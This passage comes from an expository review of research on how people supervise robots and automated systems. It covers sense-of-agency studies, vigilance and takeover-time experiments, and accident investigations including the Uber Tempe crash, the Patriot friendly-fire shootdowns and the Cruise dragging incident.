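| The user steers it | 3.365 | 3.37 |
| The user teaches it, and it then acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.50 |
| Fully autonomous, programmed by its manufacturer | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.48 |
| A professional operator steers it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.37 |

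The last two scores are almost the same, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the actual ratings of these two robots. Without the 0.980 correction for the overlap between the two losses, the fully autonomous robot would score 0.50, below the bottom of the scale. Autonomy lowers the score by 0.865 if the user is otherwise in charge, but raises it by 0.115 if a third party is. When a third party has control, the user's sense of agency is about the same whether that person steers the robot live or programmed it in advance.

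Putting a remote worker in charge of a home robot may therefore satisfy a regulator or prevent some accidents without making the owner feel more in control. A robot that acts alone can give its owner a greater sense of agency if the owner has taught it what to do. This supports Kim, Anthis and Sebo's argument that a robot can become more autonomous without reducing a person's control.

The model adds 1.250 points for people who said they trusted the third party steering the robot. This raises the remotely steered robot's score from 1.37 to 2.62, slightly above that of the robot the user taught. A remote operator whom the owner knows and trusts might therefore preserve about as much sense of agency as programming the robot oneself.

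The descriptions of the robots differed in other ways that could have affected these scores. If users disliked the behaviour of the robot they had taught, they could take over with a controller, so that robot's advantage may come partly from this option rather than from the teaching. The fully autonomous robot could decide for itself that a chore needed doing, which is more freedom than many home robots would need. The 21 participants were also an unusual group. All were between 18 and 34, eighteen were women, and nearly all had some college education. They had watched a 90-second video and read the descriptions, but hadn't used the robot.

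### How risk changes the preference

Yang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the four robots for different household tasks. Participants mostly preferred the fully autonomous robot or the one they had taught for watering plants or fetching the post. Over 90 percent of those who stressed that these tasks were low-risk put one of the two first. Last place most often went to the robots that a professional or the user would have to steer. More than a third of participants mentioned security or trust, including one who didn't want a stranger to see their packages and perhaps their address.

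When the task was to feed the dog or play a board game with their sick mother, participants' most common first choice was to steer the robot themselves. They disagreed about the second choice. Some wanted a professional operator because they thought a human should be involved, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. But 43 percent preferred the robot they had taught over the professional, including everyone who expressed distrust of third parties.

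For tasks that could endanger someone's health, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, people overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous robot last. They also wanted to be more involved in a task when a robot helped than when a person did.

The same people wanted an unsupervised robot for the post but rejected one for the medicine. Concern about the consequences of mistakes would explain this difference better than a general fear of autonomous machines, which should have affected both choices. But their first choice for risky tasks isn't necessarily the safest. Some participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer themselves because they doubted their ability to control it.

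An earlier experiment at the University of Hertfordshire in England also found that people were happy to delegate a chore. A companion robot could start a cleaning robot by itself, ask the user first, or send the user to start it. People preferred that it start the cleaning robot by itself. Participants with more controlling personalities were more likely to want a more autonomous robot. This may be because people feel in control when the floor gets cleaned without any effort from them, even if they don't approve every step. Requests for approval add work, and they protect the user only if there is something worth checking.

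### When better performance feels like less control

For people with disabilities, a robotic arm may be the only way to pick up a cup without asking for help. Full automation demands the least physical effort from them, but they may still want some control. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni in which more autonomy improved performance at grasping objects but reduced the user's sense of agency. They also describe research on feeding robots in which users found full autonomy undesirable because they wanted to be in control at different points of the robot's movement.

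PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* describes a comparison of three ways to operate a brain-controlled assistive robot. With full automation, participants finished fastest, made the least mental effort and gave the highest ratings for ease of use, but they felt less in control. In the most manual version, they had to manage navigation, object choice and commands, and many found it tiring. Shared control was slower and took more effort than full automation, but it gave participants a stronger sense of agency and succeeded more often, in 80 percent of tasks compared with 66.7 percent.

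Operators who are not disabled also seem to lose some sense of agency when a robot helps them. In a 2024 experiment by Woźniak and others, described in the research summary *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, people steered a real humanoid robot through physical tasks while it gave them varying amounts of help. When the robot did more by itself, the work was more efficient, but the operators felt less responsible for the outcome. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that simply crediting a robot with intentions can weaken people's feeling that they control their own actions.

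This complicates the idea of reassuring people by keeping a human in control. A company may point to the operator as the responsible person while the operator feels less and less responsible as the robot improves. To find out whether such operators also supervise worse, experiments on attention and takeovers are more useful than ratings of how people feel.

Researchers also use the terms "autonomy" and "agency" inconsistently. In their systematic review, *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025) point out that the definitions of the two are intertwined. One questionnaire may measure whether people felt they caused a movement, and another whether they had any say in the plan. If the user of a feeding robot chooses each mouthful but the robot makes every movement, the robot could score well on the second and badly on the first.

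### Short encounters

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Yang's participants, the Bielefeld students and the Viennese viewers all judged robots from videos or descriptions, and Woźniak's players interacted with theirs on a screen. These methods let researchers safely change one detail of a robot, even one that may not exist yet. But someone who only imagines standing beside a robot arm is in no danger from it. In a real factory they might be more frightened, or they might notice within an hour that the arm is slow and dull.

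In 2007 Kheng Lee Koay and colleagues reported that people who were brought back to the same robot repeatedly wanted more control as they became used to it. This is one of the few results from longer contact, and those results don't suggest that people simply get used to giving up control. The participants may have wanted more control because they had learned what the robot could do and had formed their own ideas about how it should do it. That would also fit Batur and Pendyala's finding that riders in self-driving cars were as keen as everyone else to be able to take the controls.

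## Experiments on how well people supervise machines

People who want to be able to take control of a machine may still fail to notice when they should. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, though mostly with radar screens, simulated control rooms and driving simulators rather than robots. The jobs are similar in that someone watches a machine that nearly always works and has to step in when it doesn't.

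### The clock test

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why watchkeepers' attention faded. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock-like dial in regular steps, and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

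*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on this decline, reports Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on how well people were doing reduced or eliminated it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company probably can't solve the problem by telling its operators to concentrate.

Later researchers disagreed about what declines. A tired watcher may become worse at telling a real signal from a harmless event, or may only become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity as:

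d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose an operator catches 85 percent of a robot's errors and raises a false alarm at 5 percent of harmless events, which gives a d′ of 2.68. An hour later he catches only 75 percent. If his false alarms have also fallen, to about 2.2 percent, d′ is still 2.68 and he has only become more reluctant to act. If they are still at 5 percent, d′ has dropped to 2.32, so he has become worse at recognising errors.

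In 1963 Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell during a watch, while Broadbent and Gregory found that it didn't. *The vigilance decrement* describes how the evidence for falling sensitivity has recently been challenged. Many experiments produced very few false alarms, and some watchers may have stopped looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, which can look in the data like a mixture of reluctance to respond and poor sensitivity. The cause matters to an employer because an operator who has stopped looking needs a break or an alarm, while a reluctant one may only need to know that he won't get into trouble for intervening needlessly.

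Rare signals are also easier to miss. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. A larger disc appeared in 2 to 36 percent of rows. When larger discs were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and gave fewer false alarms. This supports Bainbridge's worry that a supervisor becomes less effective as the machine improves. But even the lowest rate, one row in 50, is far higher than the rate at which a good delivery robot makes serious errors.

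Attention doesn't fade in every monitoring task. In a 1977 simulation of air traffic control, 48 men watched 4, 8 or 16 targets on a screen for two hours. Those with 16 targets took longer and longer to notice critical changes, but those with 4 or 8 did not slow down. The number of robots assigned to each worker may therefore affect attention as well as waiting times.

Outside the laboratory, people can stop watching much sooner than Mackworth's volunteers did. In *Driving While Blind* (Belfiore, 2016), the roboticist Sanjiv Singh recalls showing sponsors an experimental robot lawn mower the size of a golf cart. After a few minutes they were so comfortable that they turned their backs on its whirling blades to discuss its potential, and his team had to warn them that it could make an error. People who lose their fear of a machine may therefore become worse at supervising it. *Effect of Partially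 Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on drivers of partially automated cars as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on.

### When the automation fails

In clock tests, people only watch. In other experiments, they work with an automatic system until the researchers switch it off or make it fail. David Kaber and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2000 with a simulated remote-controlled robot that handled nuclear material. At higher levels of automation, people performed somewhat better in normal operation and reported a lower workload. After a failure, those who had worked at higher levels tended to do worse by hand, and they had also been less aware of what was going on.

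Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. A negative correlation means that a measure tended to fall as automation increased.

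| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in normal operation is better established than the harm after a failure. Only five of the nine experiments on failures showed worse performance with more automation. Awareness fell in five of eleven experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The correlations also show only how consistently a measure rose or fell, not by how much, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many extra accidents to expect.

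The trade-off was much stronger in experiments that compared systems that only gave people information with systems that also chose what to do. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that people cope better with failures if they have been making the decisions themselves. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same three researchers, so it is weaker evidence than a correlation that large would usually be.

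### Whether professionals do better

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Trained operators might stay aware of a system even when it does most of the work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different amounts of automation. More automation made the crews more aware of the situation, and it neither reduced their workload nor harmed their performance when something failed.

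Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect properly. Their most important objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system guiding the crews kept working. More automation could well help people manage faults, as long as the automation itself doesn't break down. The equivalent for a delivery robot would be a jammed wheel that the robot correctly reports to its supervisor. The supervisor has a harder task if the robot's software wrongly judges a gap in traffic to be safe and reports nothing.

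They also objected that:

- the awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time;
- the experiment had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance in a failure;
- with eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference;
- the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so simple experiments are a poor guide to how people will perform in complex systems. If so, their results from nuclear crews may also reveal little about a worker supervising twenty delivery robots. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for professionals in real workplaces.

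A simulated air traffic control experiment from 2025 shows that less automation isn't always safer when the automation fails. The 192 participants used a system that highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict, a system that resolved the conflicts itself, or both, and the automation failed once. When it failed, the share of people who missed the problem was 42 percentage points higher among those who had only the highlighting than among those who had only the system that resolved conflicts. The people with only the highlighting had apparently come to depend on it to know where to look. So a person who makes every decision can still miss a failure if a machine directs their attention.

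### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have studied takeovers mostly in cars. Takeover time usually runs from the alert, or from the event that requires action, to the driver's first deliberate response. A response commonly counts as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 percent.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation, based on 520 mean times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in all. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 91 metres in that time. The mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Some of the range therefore reflects how much time drivers were given rather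 than how quickly they could have responded.

Holding a device such as a phone delayed drivers' responses by 1.33 seconds on average, in which time a car at that speed travels another 44 metres. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers who had their eyes closed beforehand were 1.19 seconds slower, although few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

People took back control a full second faster on their second attempt than on their first. Drivers in experiments know that a takeover is likely and often face several, so their times may be shorter than those of someone who has to intervene once a year. A separate review of 36 papers found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simpler experiments with less realistic simulators. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the simulator's realism made no significant difference to takeover time.

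Takeovers seem to be faster in real cars than in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported from four manufacturers' cars. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, which may explain the difference. An ordinary owner reading a message is more like the people in the simulators.

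Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these drivers' times followed a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, about one driver in twelve would have needed more than 7 seconds, a limit that researchers often use. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about the 129 studies and describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

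Drivers can take much longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Claims Journal (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton found drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in non-critical conditions. According to the magazine Eureka, the 26 drivers were in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and received a request every 30 to 45 seconds. At that speed, a car covers half a mile in 25.7 seconds. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so this doesn't show how they would respond to an emergency, but it suggests that a car should ask well in advance if it needs its driver to take over at a motorway exit.

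### Regaining the wheel and regaining understanding

Drivers can take the wheel before they know what is happening on the road. In one simulator experiment, people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, then had either four or six seconds' warning before they had to drive. The researchers tracked whether they looked at latent hazards, places where a danger might appear. Drivers given four seconds, which is longer than the average takeover time, looked at 29 percent of these places, and drivers given six seconds looked at 47 percent.

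*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who resumed control four, six, eight or twelve seconds before a latent hazard with drivers who had been in control throughout. Those who had driven throughout detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those given four seconds. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had driven throughout. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research finding that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness.

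The next table shows how far a car, or a delivery robot moving at a brisk walking pace, would travel in each of these times if it didn't slow down.

| What the person has achieved | Time | Car at 120 km/h | Robot at 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deliberate steering or braking, on average | 2.72 s | 91 m | 4.5 m |
| Awareness after a visual distraction | 7 s | 233 m | 12 m |
| Anticipating hazards as well as a continuous driver | 8 s | 267 m | 13 m |
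| Slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's test | 25.7 s | 857 m | 43 m |

Even a slow robot could cross a whole traffic lane before an inattentive supervisor responded, and could cross most ordinary streets before he understood the situation. The times in the table come from people in a real or simulated driver's seat, whereas a remote worker sees the street through a few cameras. If the video arrives half a second late, the robot is 0.8 metres ahead of where he sees it. A robot that waits at the kerb for approval gives him time to look around. If it crosses by itself while he watches, he should start studying the junction several seconds before it sets off.

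### Remedies

Some remedies help people notice a failure or avoid a collision, which are the results that matter for safety. Others only get people to look in the right direction or to respond faster, though not necessarily better. These can help too.

Short breaks improve detection, at least in the laboratory. In 1958 Jenkins had people watch a clock-like display while responding to flashes of light. Without breaks, they noticed fewer signals and responded more slowly as the session went on. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both problems. An employer with several supervisors in an office could easily schedule such breaks, but a driver alone in a car has no one to take over.

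Alerts clearly help people take over faster. In the 129 studies, drivers took control 0.58 seconds sooner with an alert than without one. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual alert, though only a few studies made that comparison. But a separate analysis of 51 studies found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less stable lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. The speed itself may not cause these problems, since drivers react fastest in the most urgent situations, which are also the most dangerous. Still, a designer who tests an alert only by how quickly people grab the wheel could choose one that makes them overreact.

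In the 2025 air traffic experiment, highlighting had a more direct benefit. When the system that resolved conflicts failed but the highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlighting and missed it 8 percentage points less often. When both failed together, they missed it 15 points more often than people who had never had highlighting. The alert therefore needs to be independent of the system it monitors, so that the same fault doesn't disable both.

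Giving drivers more time to take over improves both their awareness and their driving, up to a point. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with more time took over more steadily and had fewer accidents. They also compared the warning times researchers recommended with the times drivers took, and found that drivers needed an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds as a buffer. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour would have to detect the problem about 288 metres away to give them that long. In one experiment with buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen limit.

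Giving drivers more time to take over eventually stops helping, and they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer. This is a form of adjustable autonomy, because the machine adapts the timing of the handover to the person. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs more testing. It also assumes that the car can predict its own failure, which it can do at the end of a mapped area but not when it has mistaken a lorry for the sky.

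Gaze monitoring could help the car predict a delayed response. Liang and colleagues describe gaze direction as a strong predictor, but warn that poor light or a blocked camera can disrupt the measurement. They inconsistently describe the technology as ready for use in one passage and "emerging" in another. Detecting that a driver is looking at a phone can prevent a crash only if the car then warns him earlier, slows down or refuses to continue. Eye tracking also can't show whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

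Sheridan recommended leaving people something to do. "If there’s too little to do, a person just loses interest," he told Belfiore. His example was a smart cruise control that manages the car's speed while the driver steers. In the terms his group had used for undersea arms, this is sharing control rather than trading it. The 2014 meta-analysis gives the idea some support. People handled failures better if they had kept making decisions, but they lost some of the benefits of automation in normal operation. But a review of driving studies, also from 2014, found that drivers using adaptive cruise control became less aware of the road when they took up other tasks, just as they did when the car also steered.

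## Accident investigations

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure, using video, data logs and interviews to establish what the supervisor saw and did. In experiments, by contrast, researchers decide when a machine will fail and count how many people notice. Accident reports describe employees doing real jobs in real danger, which most experiments can't. But agencies investigate crashes, not the cases where an operator brakes in time, so their reports can explain how supervision fails but can't show how often it does.

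### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person aboard, had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

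The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
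| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then settles on "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer round an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

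Uber added the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause let the software check the hazard and gave the operator time to act. But the software didn't alert her when the pause began, so the design worked only if she had already noticed the danger. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car only sounded an alert and slowed gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for a driver to take over.

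Vasquez could have seen Herzberg before the crash. A police officer who later drove the same car along the road at night could see a colleague standing near the median kerb from 637 feet away. Because the road curved, even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or at least reduced its force.

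Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down at the console, where the NTSB found she had put her personal phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could still respond promptly to an alert, but she missed a hazard that came without one.

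The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. In autumn 2017 the company had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Supervisors rarely looked at video from the cameras facing the operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because occasional checks caught so many operators, Vasquez's behaviour looks like a predictable result of the job rather than one employee's lapse.

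Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which needed no human attention, whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

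Uber relied on a person to cover a gap that an automatic brake might have covered better. After the crash, it strengthened human supervision by putting two people in each car again and adding a camera that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's automatic brakes switched on.

### A driver's car in Florida

Vasquez had at least three weeks of training. Someone who buys a car with driver assistance may get none, though using it requires the same constant attention.

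In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed but required him to keep watching the road. Neither he nor the car braked. Federal investigators estimated that he could have seen the lorry for at least seven seconds before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

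The takeover experiments suggest that seven seconds might have been just enough for him to avoid the lorry if something had made him look up at once. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to this crash and to another in Culver City, California, in January 2018. It recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and alert them when they aren't. By late 2019 most had replied, describing plans or work in progress.

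In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using a partially automated system. He pleaded no contest and received probation.

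### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot waits for an operator's confirmation, as Nahavandi described, only in semi-automatic mode. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. He writes that the Army came to rely on automatic mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step.

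During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began its descent, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

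Unlike Vasquez, the crew were paying attention, but they had very little information that could have contradicted the software:

- The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the airmen didn't know about.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture.

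The British board of inquiry also criticised the software's criteria, which covered missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The crew could have stopped the launch in the minute they had, but their training and instruments gave them little reason to.

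Commanders responded by adding a human check. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April the radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, taking the launchers off standby caused the first available one to fire. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

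US Central Command gave a different explanation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It found that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made them all more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, several people were watching and nobody stopped the attack. Extra supervisors add little protection if they all rely on similar radar data and take each other's agreement as confirmation.

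The crews also had to find a few enemy missiles among a huge number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software had correctly handled every flight except the two that Patriots shot down. It would have been right about 99.995 percent of friendly flights, yet the operators would have had 11 alarms, two of them false:

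2 / (9 + 2) = 18 percent

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft. An operator can be right that the machine almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and still be wrong to trust it when it reports a missile.

Hawley writes that tests had given the Army reason to know about the misclassification problem, but the crews' training never covered it. A general later asked him how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

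The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a complex machine. The Army began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, but it didn't make the training much longer.

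After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The Patriots did not fire again in that phase of the war, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But the rule left soldiers on the ground more exposed, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more missiles came.

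### Nobody aboard in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, had nobody aboard. It braked, hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its routine for pulling out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. The manoeuvre was supposed to bring the car to a safe stop, but this depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit.

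Cruise had remote staff, but the car moved without requesting their input. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the first video to reach the remote assistance centre ended before the car dragged the woman, and that the full recording arrived only hours later. Engineers working on the same inquiry concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. This is a good argument for having a person in the car, but a much weaker one for a remote supervisor, who would have needed to see the woman under the car and stop it within seconds.

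Regulators also depended on what Cruise showed them. The next day, company staff played video of the crash to officials but didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports to the federal road safety agency. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

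### Interventions that worked

The NTSB's Tempe report also describes an operator who probably prevented a worse crash. Another Uber test car was driving itself when an oncoming vehicle entered its lane. The operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car, which is usually much less serious than a head-on collision. It is unknown whether the software would also have avoided the oncoming vehicle.

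This intervention appears in the report only because it ended in a crash, which put it on the list of 37 crashes and incidents that Uber gave investigators. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death, and operators said they often met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Presumably the operator sometimes braked in time and the software sometimes handled the situation itself, but the NTSB doesn't say how often each happened. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate what share of the software's errors the operators caught.

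Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery in Iraq, may have witnessed a successful intervention. He compared the false targets on the battery's screens to a bad science fiction film. In his account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, shouted "Don't shoot!" in the command post. This is one journalist's recollection, not an official finding. If the technician was right, he may have been better placed than the crew to doubt the machine, because he worked for the company that built it and the Army had trained the crew to trust it.

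### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. According to LAist, her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the television show, and that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

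Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system similarly takes the blame when it fails, despite having limited control over it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her argument applies even when the operator is partly at fault. Vasquez neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job, removed her colleague and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

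Something similar happened after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024). The article traces several military accidents to decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years earlier, when the people who would use the equipment had little say. In one example, Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the user's skill doesn't remove this problem. Even among pilots, interfaces contribute to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much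 on a machine's output.

But operators don't always take the blame. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley thought a reprimand unjustified, and Central Command announced it would discipline nobody. The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal fault, attributed the Tempe crash to Vasquez, Uber, Herzberg and the state of Arizona. Elish's idea describes a common risk, and how far it applies depends on who investigates and what powers they have.

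Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, ran three experiments on how people assign blame for accidents. In the first two, with 145 and 143 participants, people read short descriptions of accidents that were identical except that some involved an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". They blamed the robot more than the machine, by 0.29 and 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. They also credited the robot with more agency, such as self-control, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame.

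In the first experiment, people blamed a manager responsible for safety equally in both versions. The third experiment varied a military robot's sophistication instead of its label. Its 282 participants read about a raid in which the robot fired its machine gun and a girl later died.

| Who received the blame | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
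| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |

People blamed the more sophisticated robot more, but they blamed both humans much more than either version of the robot. The small changes in the humans' scores were not statistically significant. The two versions also differed in how closely a human oversaw the robot, so people may have been reacting partly to that difference. If so, that is bad for operators, who would keep the same share of the blame with less control.

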